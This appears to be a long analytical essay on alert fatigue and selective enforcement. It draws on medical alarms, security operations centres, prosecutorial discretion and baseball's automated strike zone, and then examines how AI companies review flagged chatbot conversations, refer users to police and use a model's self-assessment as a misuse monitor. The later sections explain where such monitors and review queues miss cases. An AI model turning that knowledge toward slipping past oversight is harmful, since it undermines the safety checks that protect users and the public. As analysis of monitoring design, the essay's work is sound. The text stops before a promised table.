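Doctors dismiss alerts about as readily as programmers do. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts about their prescriptions. Expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore reflect either good judgment or carelessness, depending on the hospital.

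*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices that had removed unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. At the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The two groups differ in more than their software, but the gap is consistent with people responding to the quality of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. About 68% were appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

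Checking a sample like this is the only way to tell sound dismissals from careless ones, and nobody has published such a check for the prompts that Claude Code users approve.

Bedside monitors in intensive care, which track heart rhythm, blood pressure and breathing, raise far more alarms than prescribing software. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five units with 77 beds for 31 days. They counted 2.6 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 abnormal-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Brushing one's teeth can set off the most urgent kind of alarm. Even among 168 true alarms for a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

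Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. To illustrate the consequences, they cite a patient's death that made headlines in 2010. Several alarms for a low heart rate sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest, but none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. One death can't show how common such failures are, but *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews broader evidence. Of its 48 studies of alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

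Staff who complain about alerts are at least still noticing them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, some participants felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. An operator who surveys reviewers about fatigue could therefore get the most reassuring answers where flags no longer affect reviewers' decisions.

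### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals also use predictive models that resemble AI monitors more closely than heart-rate alarms do. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, offers one for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a risk score, and a high score triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its recall was therefore 33%, its precision 12% and its lift 1.8. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, doctors would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis,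 even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Even those figures overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had often recognised the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the patients whose sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. A doctor who learned to ignore these alerts would have had good reason to, but would occasionally have overlooked one of those 183 patients.

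Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version is clearly better than the old one, with a precision of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%, when the threshold is set to catch 60% of cases. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

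At the Cleveland hospital in the study, 1.8% of the visits analysed involved sepsis, so a precision of 20% meant that a flagged visit was about 11 times as likely to involve sepsis as the average visit. Neither validation study measured whether staff still treat such alerts as informative after months of mostly false ones.

### Security analysts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for intruders, do the closest existing equivalent to reviewing flagged agent runs. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

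The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey answers varied widely. One participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. An earlier interview study by other researchers found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

The disagreement partly depends on what counts as false. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts attributed most of the flood to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. One tool kept correctly reporting outdated versions of Java, which many companies choose to keep running. Broad rules produce these benign triggers, but weak detection also caused false alarms. A furniture seller set off an alarm for database attacks each time it sold a "drop table", because those words are also a database command that deletes a table. The analysts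 couldn't switch the alarm off, since a real attack might use the same words.

Pressure from customers also increases the number of alerts. Some of the centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and interviewees described analysts who pass on almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. Like the banks in Takáts's model, they protect themselves by reporting too much, and the customer's staff then have to sort through the reports.

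The best-known failure occurred in 2013, when attackers installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' data. A $1.6 million tool detected the software, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, and note that most security teams avoid automatic responses because false alarms could disrupt the business. People who distrust alarms can therefore turn off automatic safeguards as well as ignore warnings.

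Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of a security centre on real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample was small, and accuracy may be lower in daily work, when employees are clearing a queue rather than answering a researcher's questions. The poor explanations are also a problem, because a supervisor who reads them later can't tell a sound decision from a lucky one.

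### When a monitor is nearly always right

A very accurate monitor creates the opposite danger, automation complacency, in which people check a system less as it proves more reliable. This over-reliance is harder to notice than alert fatigue. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), by a consultant on AI governance, explains why. A false alarm annoys someone immediately, so people complain and engineers fix it. When a monitor wrongly passes a fraudulent payment, the records contain no flag, no decision and no name. The loss appears weeks later, often in a different department.

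Experiments confirm that people often accept a reliable system's mistakes. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants used an automated aid that was right 87% of the time and accepted its recommendation in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. Explaining the aid's reasoning raised their trust but didn't help them catch its errors. Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) followed wrong advice in 68% of cases, compared with 85% in a similar earlier study. These experiments tested whether people accept visible advice. People may find it even easier to trust a monitor when it raises no alert, because there is nothing on the screen to question.

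A better monitor can let more violations escape if people stop checking the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of violations and people reviewing the unflagged cases catch half of those, so 5% escape. If an improved monitor misses 6% but people stop looking, 6% escape. Without the human checks, fewer violations escape than before only if the monitor's miss rate falls by more than half. The harm from complacency therefore depends on how good those checks were.

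Users' responses to prompts in Claude Code seem to have been a poor safeguard. In auto mode, users rely on a classifier to flag problems instead of responding to prompts. In the tester study, this would have lost just six catches out of 1,053 and gained 800. Careful reading is worthwhile where people can still add something, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The problems those users are looking for will now appear even less often, which makes them easier to miss.

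False alarms may even offer some protection against complacency. The 2026 study of driver warnings cites an experiment in which people with an unreliable alarm coped better when it missed a hazard than people whose alarm had previously been perfect, because they had learned to ignore the alarm and watch the road. Drivers can do this because they see the road directly, but a reviewer of AI agents usually has far too many runs to watch without a monitor.

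## How choosing among flags becomes the real rule

If a monitor flags nearly everyone, who faces a sanction depends more on which flags are reviewed than on the monitor. Police and prosecutors similarly choose among far more offenders than they could charge, and legal scholars have long studied how they do it.

### Three chances that multiply

A person receives a sanction, such as a warning or a ban, only if the monitor flags the case, a reviewer opens it, and the reviewer then decides to act. So

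chance of a sanction = chance of a flag × chance of selection for review × chance of a sanction after review

The chance of selection counts only flagged cases, and the chance of a sanction after review counts only the cases that reviewers open. (Where software punishes every flag by itself, both are 100%, and only the flag matters.)

If a monitor flags at least 95% of every user's cases, one user's chance of a flag can be at most about 1.05 times another's. If one user is four times as likely as another to lose an account, nearly all of that gap must come from which flags reviewers open and what they then decide. Modest differences at these two steps can produce the gap because they multiply. If reviewers open one user's flags twice as often as another's, and punish twice as often once they have opened them, that user faces four times the risk.

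### The same 400 reviews with two monitors

Each day, a hypothetical service has 100,000 sessions, 1,000 of which are violations, and enough staff to review 400 flags. Monitor A flags most sessions and Monitor B flags few. Reviewers pick flags at random and, for now, never make a mistake.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 80,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 40% |
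| Share of flags reviewed | 0.5% | 20% |
| Violations found in 400 reviews | 4 or 5 | 160 |
| Chance of review for a violation | 0.45% | 16% |
| Chance of review for a harmless session | 0.40% | 0.24% |

To find 160 violations with Monitor A, reviewers would have to open about 14,200 flags.

Monitor A also does almost nothing to deter violations. Breaking the rule raises a session's chance of review from 0.40% to 0.45%. If sessions are independent, the chance that a reviewer opens at least one of a user's 100 sessions is 36% if the user breaks the rule in all of them and 33% if the user never does. Using the service a little less would reduce a user's chance of review more than following the rules would. With Monitor B, reviewers are almost certain to catch the user who breaks the rule every time, while the user who never breaks it has about a 22% chance of being reviewed.

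Now suppose half of the sessions come from Europe and half from Asia. Each region has 500 violations, and Monitor A flags 40,000 sessions in each, including 450 of the violations. The reviewers work European office hours and start with the newest flags, so they spend 320 of their 400 reviews on Europe and 80 on Asia. A violation in Europe has a 0.72% chance of leading to a sanction, compared with 0.18% in Asia. Over a year, the company punishes about 1,300 violations in Europe and 330 in Asia.

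Users in the two regions behaved identically, the monitor treated them identically, and the reviewers made no errors, so an audit of the monitor or the reviewers' verdicts would find nothing wrong. Worse, a manager who looked only at confirmed violations would see four times as many in Europe and might reasonably but wrongly decide to watch Europeans even more closely.

Switching to Monitor B would not remove this gap. With the same working hours, reviewers would find 128 violations a day in Europe and 32 in Asia, still a ratio of four to one. But closing the gap would become practical, because reviewing all of Monitor B's flags would take five times the staff, compared with 200 times for Monitor A's. Even partial coverage limits how unequal selection can get. If reviewers open 80% of all flags, they must open at least 60% of the Asian ones even if they open every European one, so the ratio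 can't exceed 1.7.

### Accurate reviewers and ranked flags

When 99% of flags are false alarms, innocent users depend heavily on accurate reviewers. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they open but also wrongly punish the users in 5% of the harmless sessions. They would punish about 20 innocent users and three or four violators a day with Monitor A, compared with 12 innocent users and 128 violators with Monitor B.

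But reviewers' accuracy only helps in the cases they open. Even perfect reviewers leave about 995 of the 1,000 violations unpunished under Monitor A, and how cases are selected determines which ones. If the problem is a broad rule rather than a weak monitor, accuracy makes even less difference, because everyone whose case a reviewer opens did break the rule.

Ranking the sessions is a better answer. Suppose Monitor A also gives each session a score, and 40% of the 400 highest-scoring sessions are violations. Reviewers who start at the top would find 160 violations, as many as with Monitor B, even though the flag alone is still nearly worthless. The company would effectively have a monitor that flags 0.4% of sessions. A high flag rate is therefore harmless if reviewers follow a good ranking. The argument that selection replaces the rule applies only to the extent that the ranking is poor or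 people depart from it.

A ranking is useful here only if it is reliable among the highest-scoring sessions. A high AUROC does not guarantee this, as Gao's monitor of hijacked agents showed. If 5,000 sessions share the highest score, reviewers have to choose 400 in some other way. The cut-off also changes with staffing. When half the reviewers are on holiday, conduct that led to a review last week no longer does, although nobody has changed the policy.

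### What fills the gap

Without a good ranking, people choose among flags by some other rule, often one that nobody formally adopted. The table lists six such rules. Fair warning here means people can tell in advance which conduct will bring a sanction.

| Selection rule | Fairness | Deterrence | Fair warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Depends on when a flag arrives | Weak, and users who learn the shifts can avoid them | None, since timing has nothing to do with conduct |
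| Complaints | Falls on people with large audiences or enemies | Discourages visible violations more than hidden ones | Possible, if the operator announces the practice |
| Publicity | Depends on what journalists notice | Many people hear of each sanction, but few violators face one | Usually arrives after the conduct |
| Customer value | Favours large accounts | Weakest for the customers with the most activity | Poor, since companies rarely advertise such leniency |
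| A reviewer's hunch | Varies between reviewers and leaves room for prejudice | Good only if the hunches are right | None, since nobody has stated the rule |
| Pretext | Punishes people for something other than the violation | Discourages whatever annoyed the official | None, since the stated reason is not the real one |

Some of these methods are worse than they sound. If reviewers read Monitor A's 400 newest flags once a day, they would cover only the last seven minutes of traffic. Hunches can work well: the security staff whom Moosmann and colleagues tested judged most alarms correctly without being able to say why. But users can't learn what to avoid from a reviewer's hunches, even accurate ones.

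Publicity can distort the choices of career-minded officials. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that an ambitious regulator may go after popular targets and neglect harms that are more widespread but less visible.

Selection is rarely random, even when nobody has written down how it works. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) reports extensive evidence that prosecutors follow predictable patterns in enforcing, and declining to enforce, many laws. That predictability is some comfort to people who deal with prosecutors often enough to learn the patterns, but everyone else has only the written law to go by.

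### Broad rules and official choice

Pretext works best when nearly everyone has broken some rule. Dickinson quotes Robert Jackson, a U.S. Supreme Court justice, who warned that a prosecutor's most dangerous power is that "he will pick people he thinks he should get" and only then look for an offence. Traffic law makes this easy. In one American case, a police officer testified that he wanted to stop a particular vehicle and had set out to find a traffic violation if at all possible, and he found one.

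A monitor that flags 95% of accounts under a broad rule gives a company grounds to act against almost any user. A manager who wants to get rid of a troublesome user can search the old flags and pick one. An appeal is unlikely to help the user, because the violation really happened.

Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, made this point about American criminal law as a whole. He argued that the definitions of crimes determine who goes to prison much less than people suppose, so anyone who reads the criminal code to find out what conduct leads to prison will be badly misled. In his view, the definitions mainly give power to prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers". Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, replied that Stuntz had misdiagnosed the problem, but did not defend the trend. Stuntz's answer, *Criminal Law's Pathology*,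 begins with what the two seemed to agree on, including that the law covers far more conduct than most people would expect.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows how a rule can become this broad by accident. Congress passed it in 1986 to stop hackers, and it forbade people to exceed their authorised access to certain computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to essentially every machine on the internet. Dickinson explains that an employee who checked personal email at work, against company policy, was then arguably committing a federal crime, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge.

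The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law covers people who obtain information they have no right to access, but not people who misuse information they may access. It said the government's reading would have made criminals of millions of ordinary people. Dickinson uses the case to make the much broader argument that we shouldn't write special laws for new technologies. The case more clearly supports narrowing an overly broad rule instead of trusting officials to apply it sensibly.

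A study of local laws offers a way to measure the problem. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, collected the ordinances of 9,239 American cities and counties. They define enforcement discretion as the degree to which a person's exposure to enforcement depends on official choice rather than on the person's own conduct. It is high when two conditions combine:

- **Breadth of exposure:** many people are possible targets, because the rule is vague or because people commonly break it.
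- **Official latitude:** the wording leaves officials free to decide whether, when, how and against whom to act.

Both breadth and latitude are needed. A law that covers a vast number of people but requires uniform enforcement leaves officials little choice. Breadth raises everyone's chance of being flagged, and latitude lets the chances of being selected and sanctioned differ from person to person.

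Peskoff and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of ordinances and pick the one that left more to officials' discretion. They made 200,000 comparisons among 10,000 ordinances and converted the results into a score for each. They then trained a smaller model to predict these scores from the text. For this and three other traits, such as how hard a law is to understand, the predictions correlated with the scores at between 0.82 and 0.94. These high correlations show only that the smaller model can closely predict the first model's judgments. Lawyers might rank the laws differently, and the scores describe what the laws permit, not how officials enforce them.

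A platform could score its own policies in the same way, but the wording wouldn't show all the discretion its staff have. A shortage of reviewers also creates discretion. Staff with 80,000 flags and time to review only 400 can't treat every violation alike, even if the policy requires it.

### What the courts require

American courts have set a high standard for finding selective enforcement illegal. One important case concerned a selection rule based on complaints. In 1980 the United States ordered young men to register for possible military service, and an estimated 674,000 failed to do so. Finding them would have been slow and expensive, so the authorities pursued only men who wrote in to say they had not registered or who were reported by others.

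Officials referred 286 names for possible prosecution. They sent letters urging the men to register, usually followed by a visit from an FBI agent, and the president added a grace period. Men who registered late were not prosecuted. By the time the case reached the appeals court, the government had indicted 13 men, about one in 52,000 of those who had failed to register, and all 13 had been vocal about not registering.

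One of them argued that the government was punishing him for his opinions. Officials had predicted in an internal memo that the policy would lead mainly to prosecutions of vocal opponents and men with religious or moral objections. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the policy anyway, in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). A defendant must show that a policy has both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, and foreseeing an effect is not the same as intending it. The Court added that judges are poorly placed to weigh the strength of a case or the government's priorities.

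The men in *Wayte* had ample warning, since officials urged them to comply. But a man who quietly ignored the law ran almost no risk, so people learned to keep quiet about breaking it. Users would learn the same thing from a chatbot company that reviews only the accounts other people report. The working hours that exposed Europeans to four times as many reviews would easily pass the Court's test, because nobody chose those hours to punish Europeans.

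The leading case on proving selective prosecution is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). The defendants, who faced charges of dealing crack cocaine, claimed that prosecutors had chosen them because they were black. They asked for the prosecutors' records and pointed out that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Court refused, holding that defendants must first produce some evidence that prosecutors declined to charge similar people of another race.

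The Court's reasoning is statistically sound. A list of 24 defendants leaves out the people prosecutors could have charged but didn't, so it can't show how prosecutors chose. But the best evidence about those people is usually in the prosecutors' own files. The Court thought defendants could manage to find such evidence, and suggested looking for suspects of other races whom federal officers knew about but only the state had prosecuted.

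It also cited an old case in which a challenge had succeeded. San Francisco had refused 200 Chinese applicants permission to run laundries in wooden buildings and granted it to 80 others in similar conditions. The comparison was possible because the city had ruled on both sets of applications. A banned chatbot user sees only the ban and can't find out how many similar flags the company ignored. The constitutional test also applies only to governments, so the user generally couldn't bring such a claim against a private company.

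### Choosing openly

If selection is unavoidable, the people in charge can at least do it deliberately. In *Police Rulemaking on Selective Enforcement*, Davis (1977) drew on 300 interviews with Chicago police and concluded that patrol officers were making most enforcement policy themselves, largely in secret and with too little guidance. In one of his examples, a new officer asks his sergeant whether he has to arrest people for smoking in an elevator. The sergeant says of course not, and his answer becomes an unwritten department rule.

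Davis wanted senior officers to study such questions, set the main priorities and publish most of them, while leaving officers room to respond to individual circumstances. Remington, reviewing Davis's earlier book *Discretionary Justice* in 1969, described its programme as confining, structuring and checking discretion. He said it also sought the best balance between fixed rules and free choice for each kind of decision. For a queue of flags, that could mean narrowing the policy, publishing the order in which reviewers take cases, and having someone else check a sample of their choices.

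The legal scholar Ronald Allen objected that police who decline to enforce a law are in effect repealing it, which only a legislature may do. Davis answered that full enforcement is impossible, so someone will leave laws unenforced in any case. Both thought narrower laws would be better but did not expect legislators to write them. These problems are much easier for a company to handle because it usually writes the policy it enforces. It can therefore announce priorities without taking over anyone else's authority, and it can narrow the policy whenever it likes.

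Openness carries a serious risk that violators will learn what they can get away with, and the Court in *Wayte* also worried that revealing an enforcement policy could undermine it. A company can limit this risk by announcing that it investigates threats of violence before spam without publishing the score at which a review begins. Even if the company says nothing, persistent violators soon find out by trial and error what goes unpunished.

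### The case for discretion

Few people would want to live under complete enforcement. Davis quotes Henry Friendly, a federal judge, who imagined the Chicago police arresting every unmarried couple living together, every boy cycling on a sidewalk and every family drinking beer at a picnic in the park. Friendly expected this to ruin the courts and cause a public outcry. Legal scholars have added that people sometimes break a rule for good reasons, that emergencies call for judgment, and that ordinary life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

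Discretion also allows for mercy. *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, defines mercy as an official's choice, out of sympathy, not to impose a punishment that the law allows. The essay opens with Davis's remark that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". George W. Bush pardoned 189 people as president, and 176 of them were white.

Taking discretion away has not worked well either. American legislators introduced mandatory minimum sentences partly to stop judges from favouring white defendants. This shifted discretion to prosecutors, who were far more likely to bring charges with mandatory sentences against black defendants. Similarly, if a company requires a fixed penalty for every confirmed violation, discretion shifts from its reviewers to whoever arranges the queue.

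The essay recommends broad, public categories instead. President Obama's clemency programme, for example, gave priority to prisoners who had served at least ten years and would have received a shorter sentence under current law. Of those who received clemency, 70.9% were black. The essay counts this as a success, although elsewhere it puts the black share of federal prisoners at 38%. Many of the eligible prisoners had been convicted of crack offences, and most people with such convictions were black, so the choice of category had a large effect on who benefited. Judging whether officials treated eligible applicants alike would require approval rates for each group.

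Mercy and context are good reasons to let reviewers use their judgment once they have opened a case, but much weaker reasons to leave the choice of cases to chance or habit. With Monitor A, 79,600 flags a day go unread. The violators behind those flags go free because nobody looked, and the essay itself does not count leniency meant to save resources as mercy.

### Baseball's automated strike zone

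Baseball shows unusually clearly what happens when an organisation tries to enforce a rule to the letter. If a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire must decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone, which the rulebook defines as a box above home plate between the batter's knees and chest. In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied how Major League Baseball taught a camera system to make these calls. They watched games and interviewed seven league executives and 11 fans.

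Automating the strike zone looked simple but took seven years. The first version used the three-dimensional box in the rulebook, and players complained that it called strikes on some steeply dropping curveballs that only clipped the box. Umpires had always called those pitches balls. The league eventually replaced the box with a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, which excluded many of them. It also set the top and bottom of the zone at 53.5% and 27% of the batter's height, because the cameras couldn't reliably measure the batting stance used in the rulebook's definition. The system now deliberately enforces a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook.

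The league also chose to have umpires call pitches instead of letting the system call every one. Each team can challenge calls until it has been wrong twice. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this arrangement, 38% preferred umpires alone and only 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%, in the same order. In the minor leagues that year, teams challenged about four calls per game, or roughly 1% of pitches.

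Wang and colleagues conclude that an enforcement system should be understood as the rule itself, because it is what people experience. They point to speed cameras, many of which fine drivers only when they exceed the posted limit by several miles per hour. A driver who knows about the margin treats the higher number as the limit.

The survey is weak evidence about bans and suspensions. Baseball fans enjoy some uncertainty and admire catchers who can make a bad pitch look like a strike, but someone who depends on an account for work is unlikely to feel the same way about unpredictable enforcement. The league's design choices are more useful here. It loosened the zone for every player at once and allowed both teams the same number of failed challenges. That is a good precedent for relaxing a rule that is too strict, but not for letting a reviewer privately decide which violators to pursue.

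Challenges also work better in baseball than appeals do on a platform. Every wrong call hurts one of the two teams, which sees the mistake and has a reason to object. When a company overlooks a violation, the violator has no reason to object, and the users it punished for the same thing never find out. Appeals can therefore correct many wrongful sanctions, but they don't fix the company's unequal choice of which violations to punish.

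## What AI companies do with flagged conversations

When a monitor flags a chatbot user, the company's staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or, in rare cases, call the police. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned one of the user's accounts eight months earlier without telling the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 a user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, explained the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

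About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, according to police. About 25 others were injured. Later that month OpenAI acknowledged the earlier ban, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

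The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter whether the monitor flagged anything on that account. Flags that nobody read would suggest that reviewers had too many to get through, while no flags would mean that the monitor missed the conversations or that they looked harmless.

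By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police. Staff can now decide there is a risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI had only banned the account under the old criteria, but O'Leary wrote that the company would report it to the police if it discovered it today.

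It is easy to write criteria that cover a known attacker, but harder to tell how many harmless users they also cover. If 1,000 accounts looked as worrying as the attacker's and only one belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would send the police after 999 harmless people. That might still be worthwhile if the police could check on people discreetly, but much less so if a referral usually meant sending armed officers to their homes.

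In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Eby had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police. Lawmakers would set that threshold, but company staff would still have to judge which conversations meet it.

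Who made the decision in June 2025 is now in dispute in court. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, the problem may have been who had the final say rather than the threshold for referral.

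Tumbler Ridge is a poor example of alert fatigue, though it is often the first case people cite of a company failing to act on a warning. The monitor flagged the right account, reviewers opened it and found a violation, and a dozen people then considered what to do. Reviewers rushing through a queue would be unlikely to give one account that much attention.

### Police referrals since the shooting

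OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests.

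OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. No court has yet established what he intended, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June. OpenAI must therefore have referred him before the third quarter began, so the case is not evidence about the 200.

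IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by *USA Today*, describes a Florida case that OpenAI reported to the police. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst began confiding in ChatGPT in March after a break-up. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and he wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month.

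OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly. The officers arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Under the plea deal he received eight years' probation, with no prison term and no formal felony conviction. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, which carries a report by the news agency EFE, confirms OpenAI's report to the FBI and the plea deal.

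This looks like a sound referral, mainly because the woman's screenshots supported it. But we can learn little from it about the looser criteria, because the man had named a victim and a deadline and might well have met the stricter standard too. Cases like this are also more likely to reach the news, since there is usually no arrest to report when the police look into a referral and find nothing.

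In both cases the police reportedly received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian man's lawyer has objected to this. OpenAI's reviewers see the surrounding conversation, but without the replies an investigator may not be able to tell whether the user was drafting a story, or whether the chatbot had encouraged the threats or tried to calm the user. The officer in Florida found the messages alarming enough on their own because they showed repeated rehearsal and planning. A more ambiguous case could look much worse to the police than it did to OpenAI.

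Anthropic has also reported users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, draws on news reports to describe two cases:

- **San Francisco, August 2026.** On a Friday afternoon, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic contacted the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a local news site that he had been joking. By early September, police had neither arrested nor charged him.
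- **Bonita Springs, Florida, six weeks later.** A woman told Claude early on a Saturday that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, and staff read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both threats named a target and mentioned a gun, so Anthropic's reasons for acting are clear. The delay in San Francisco, from Friday to Tuesday, could have been caused by a long queue, by low staffing at the weekend, or by staff investigating before they accused anyone. Only a long queue would suggest too many flags, and Anthropic hasn't published when its monitor flagged the message or when a person first read it.

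Brinsa's main complaint is that Anthropic has no published threshold for contacting the police. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to someone, but users can't tell from this when it will do so. OpenAI's published standard of "imminent and credible risk" is more informative, though people can easily disagree about how to apply it, as the debate over the Tumbler Ridge account showed.

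### How Claude rates its own conversations

Before staff can weigh up a threat, a monitor has to pick it out of an enormous number of ordinary conversations. Anthropic has given part of this job to the model that had the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how it works. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states:

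- whether the user may have asked for something harmful, and what kind of harm is involved
- how high a priority the conversation should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

Self-assessment takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate monitor would have to read everything again. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing work, whereas some separate monitors use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

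Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate.

These figures measure self-assessment's agreement with the classifier, another AI monitor, rather than its true recall and false positive rate. A harmful conversation that both monitors overlook doesn't count as a miss, and one that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm. If the classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations and never flagged a harmless one, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from 62%, if it caught nothing that the classifier missed, to 82%, if it caught everything the classifier missed.

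Even a 1% false positive rate produces a lot of flags. The table shows what would happen in a million conversations if the classifier's verdicts were always right.

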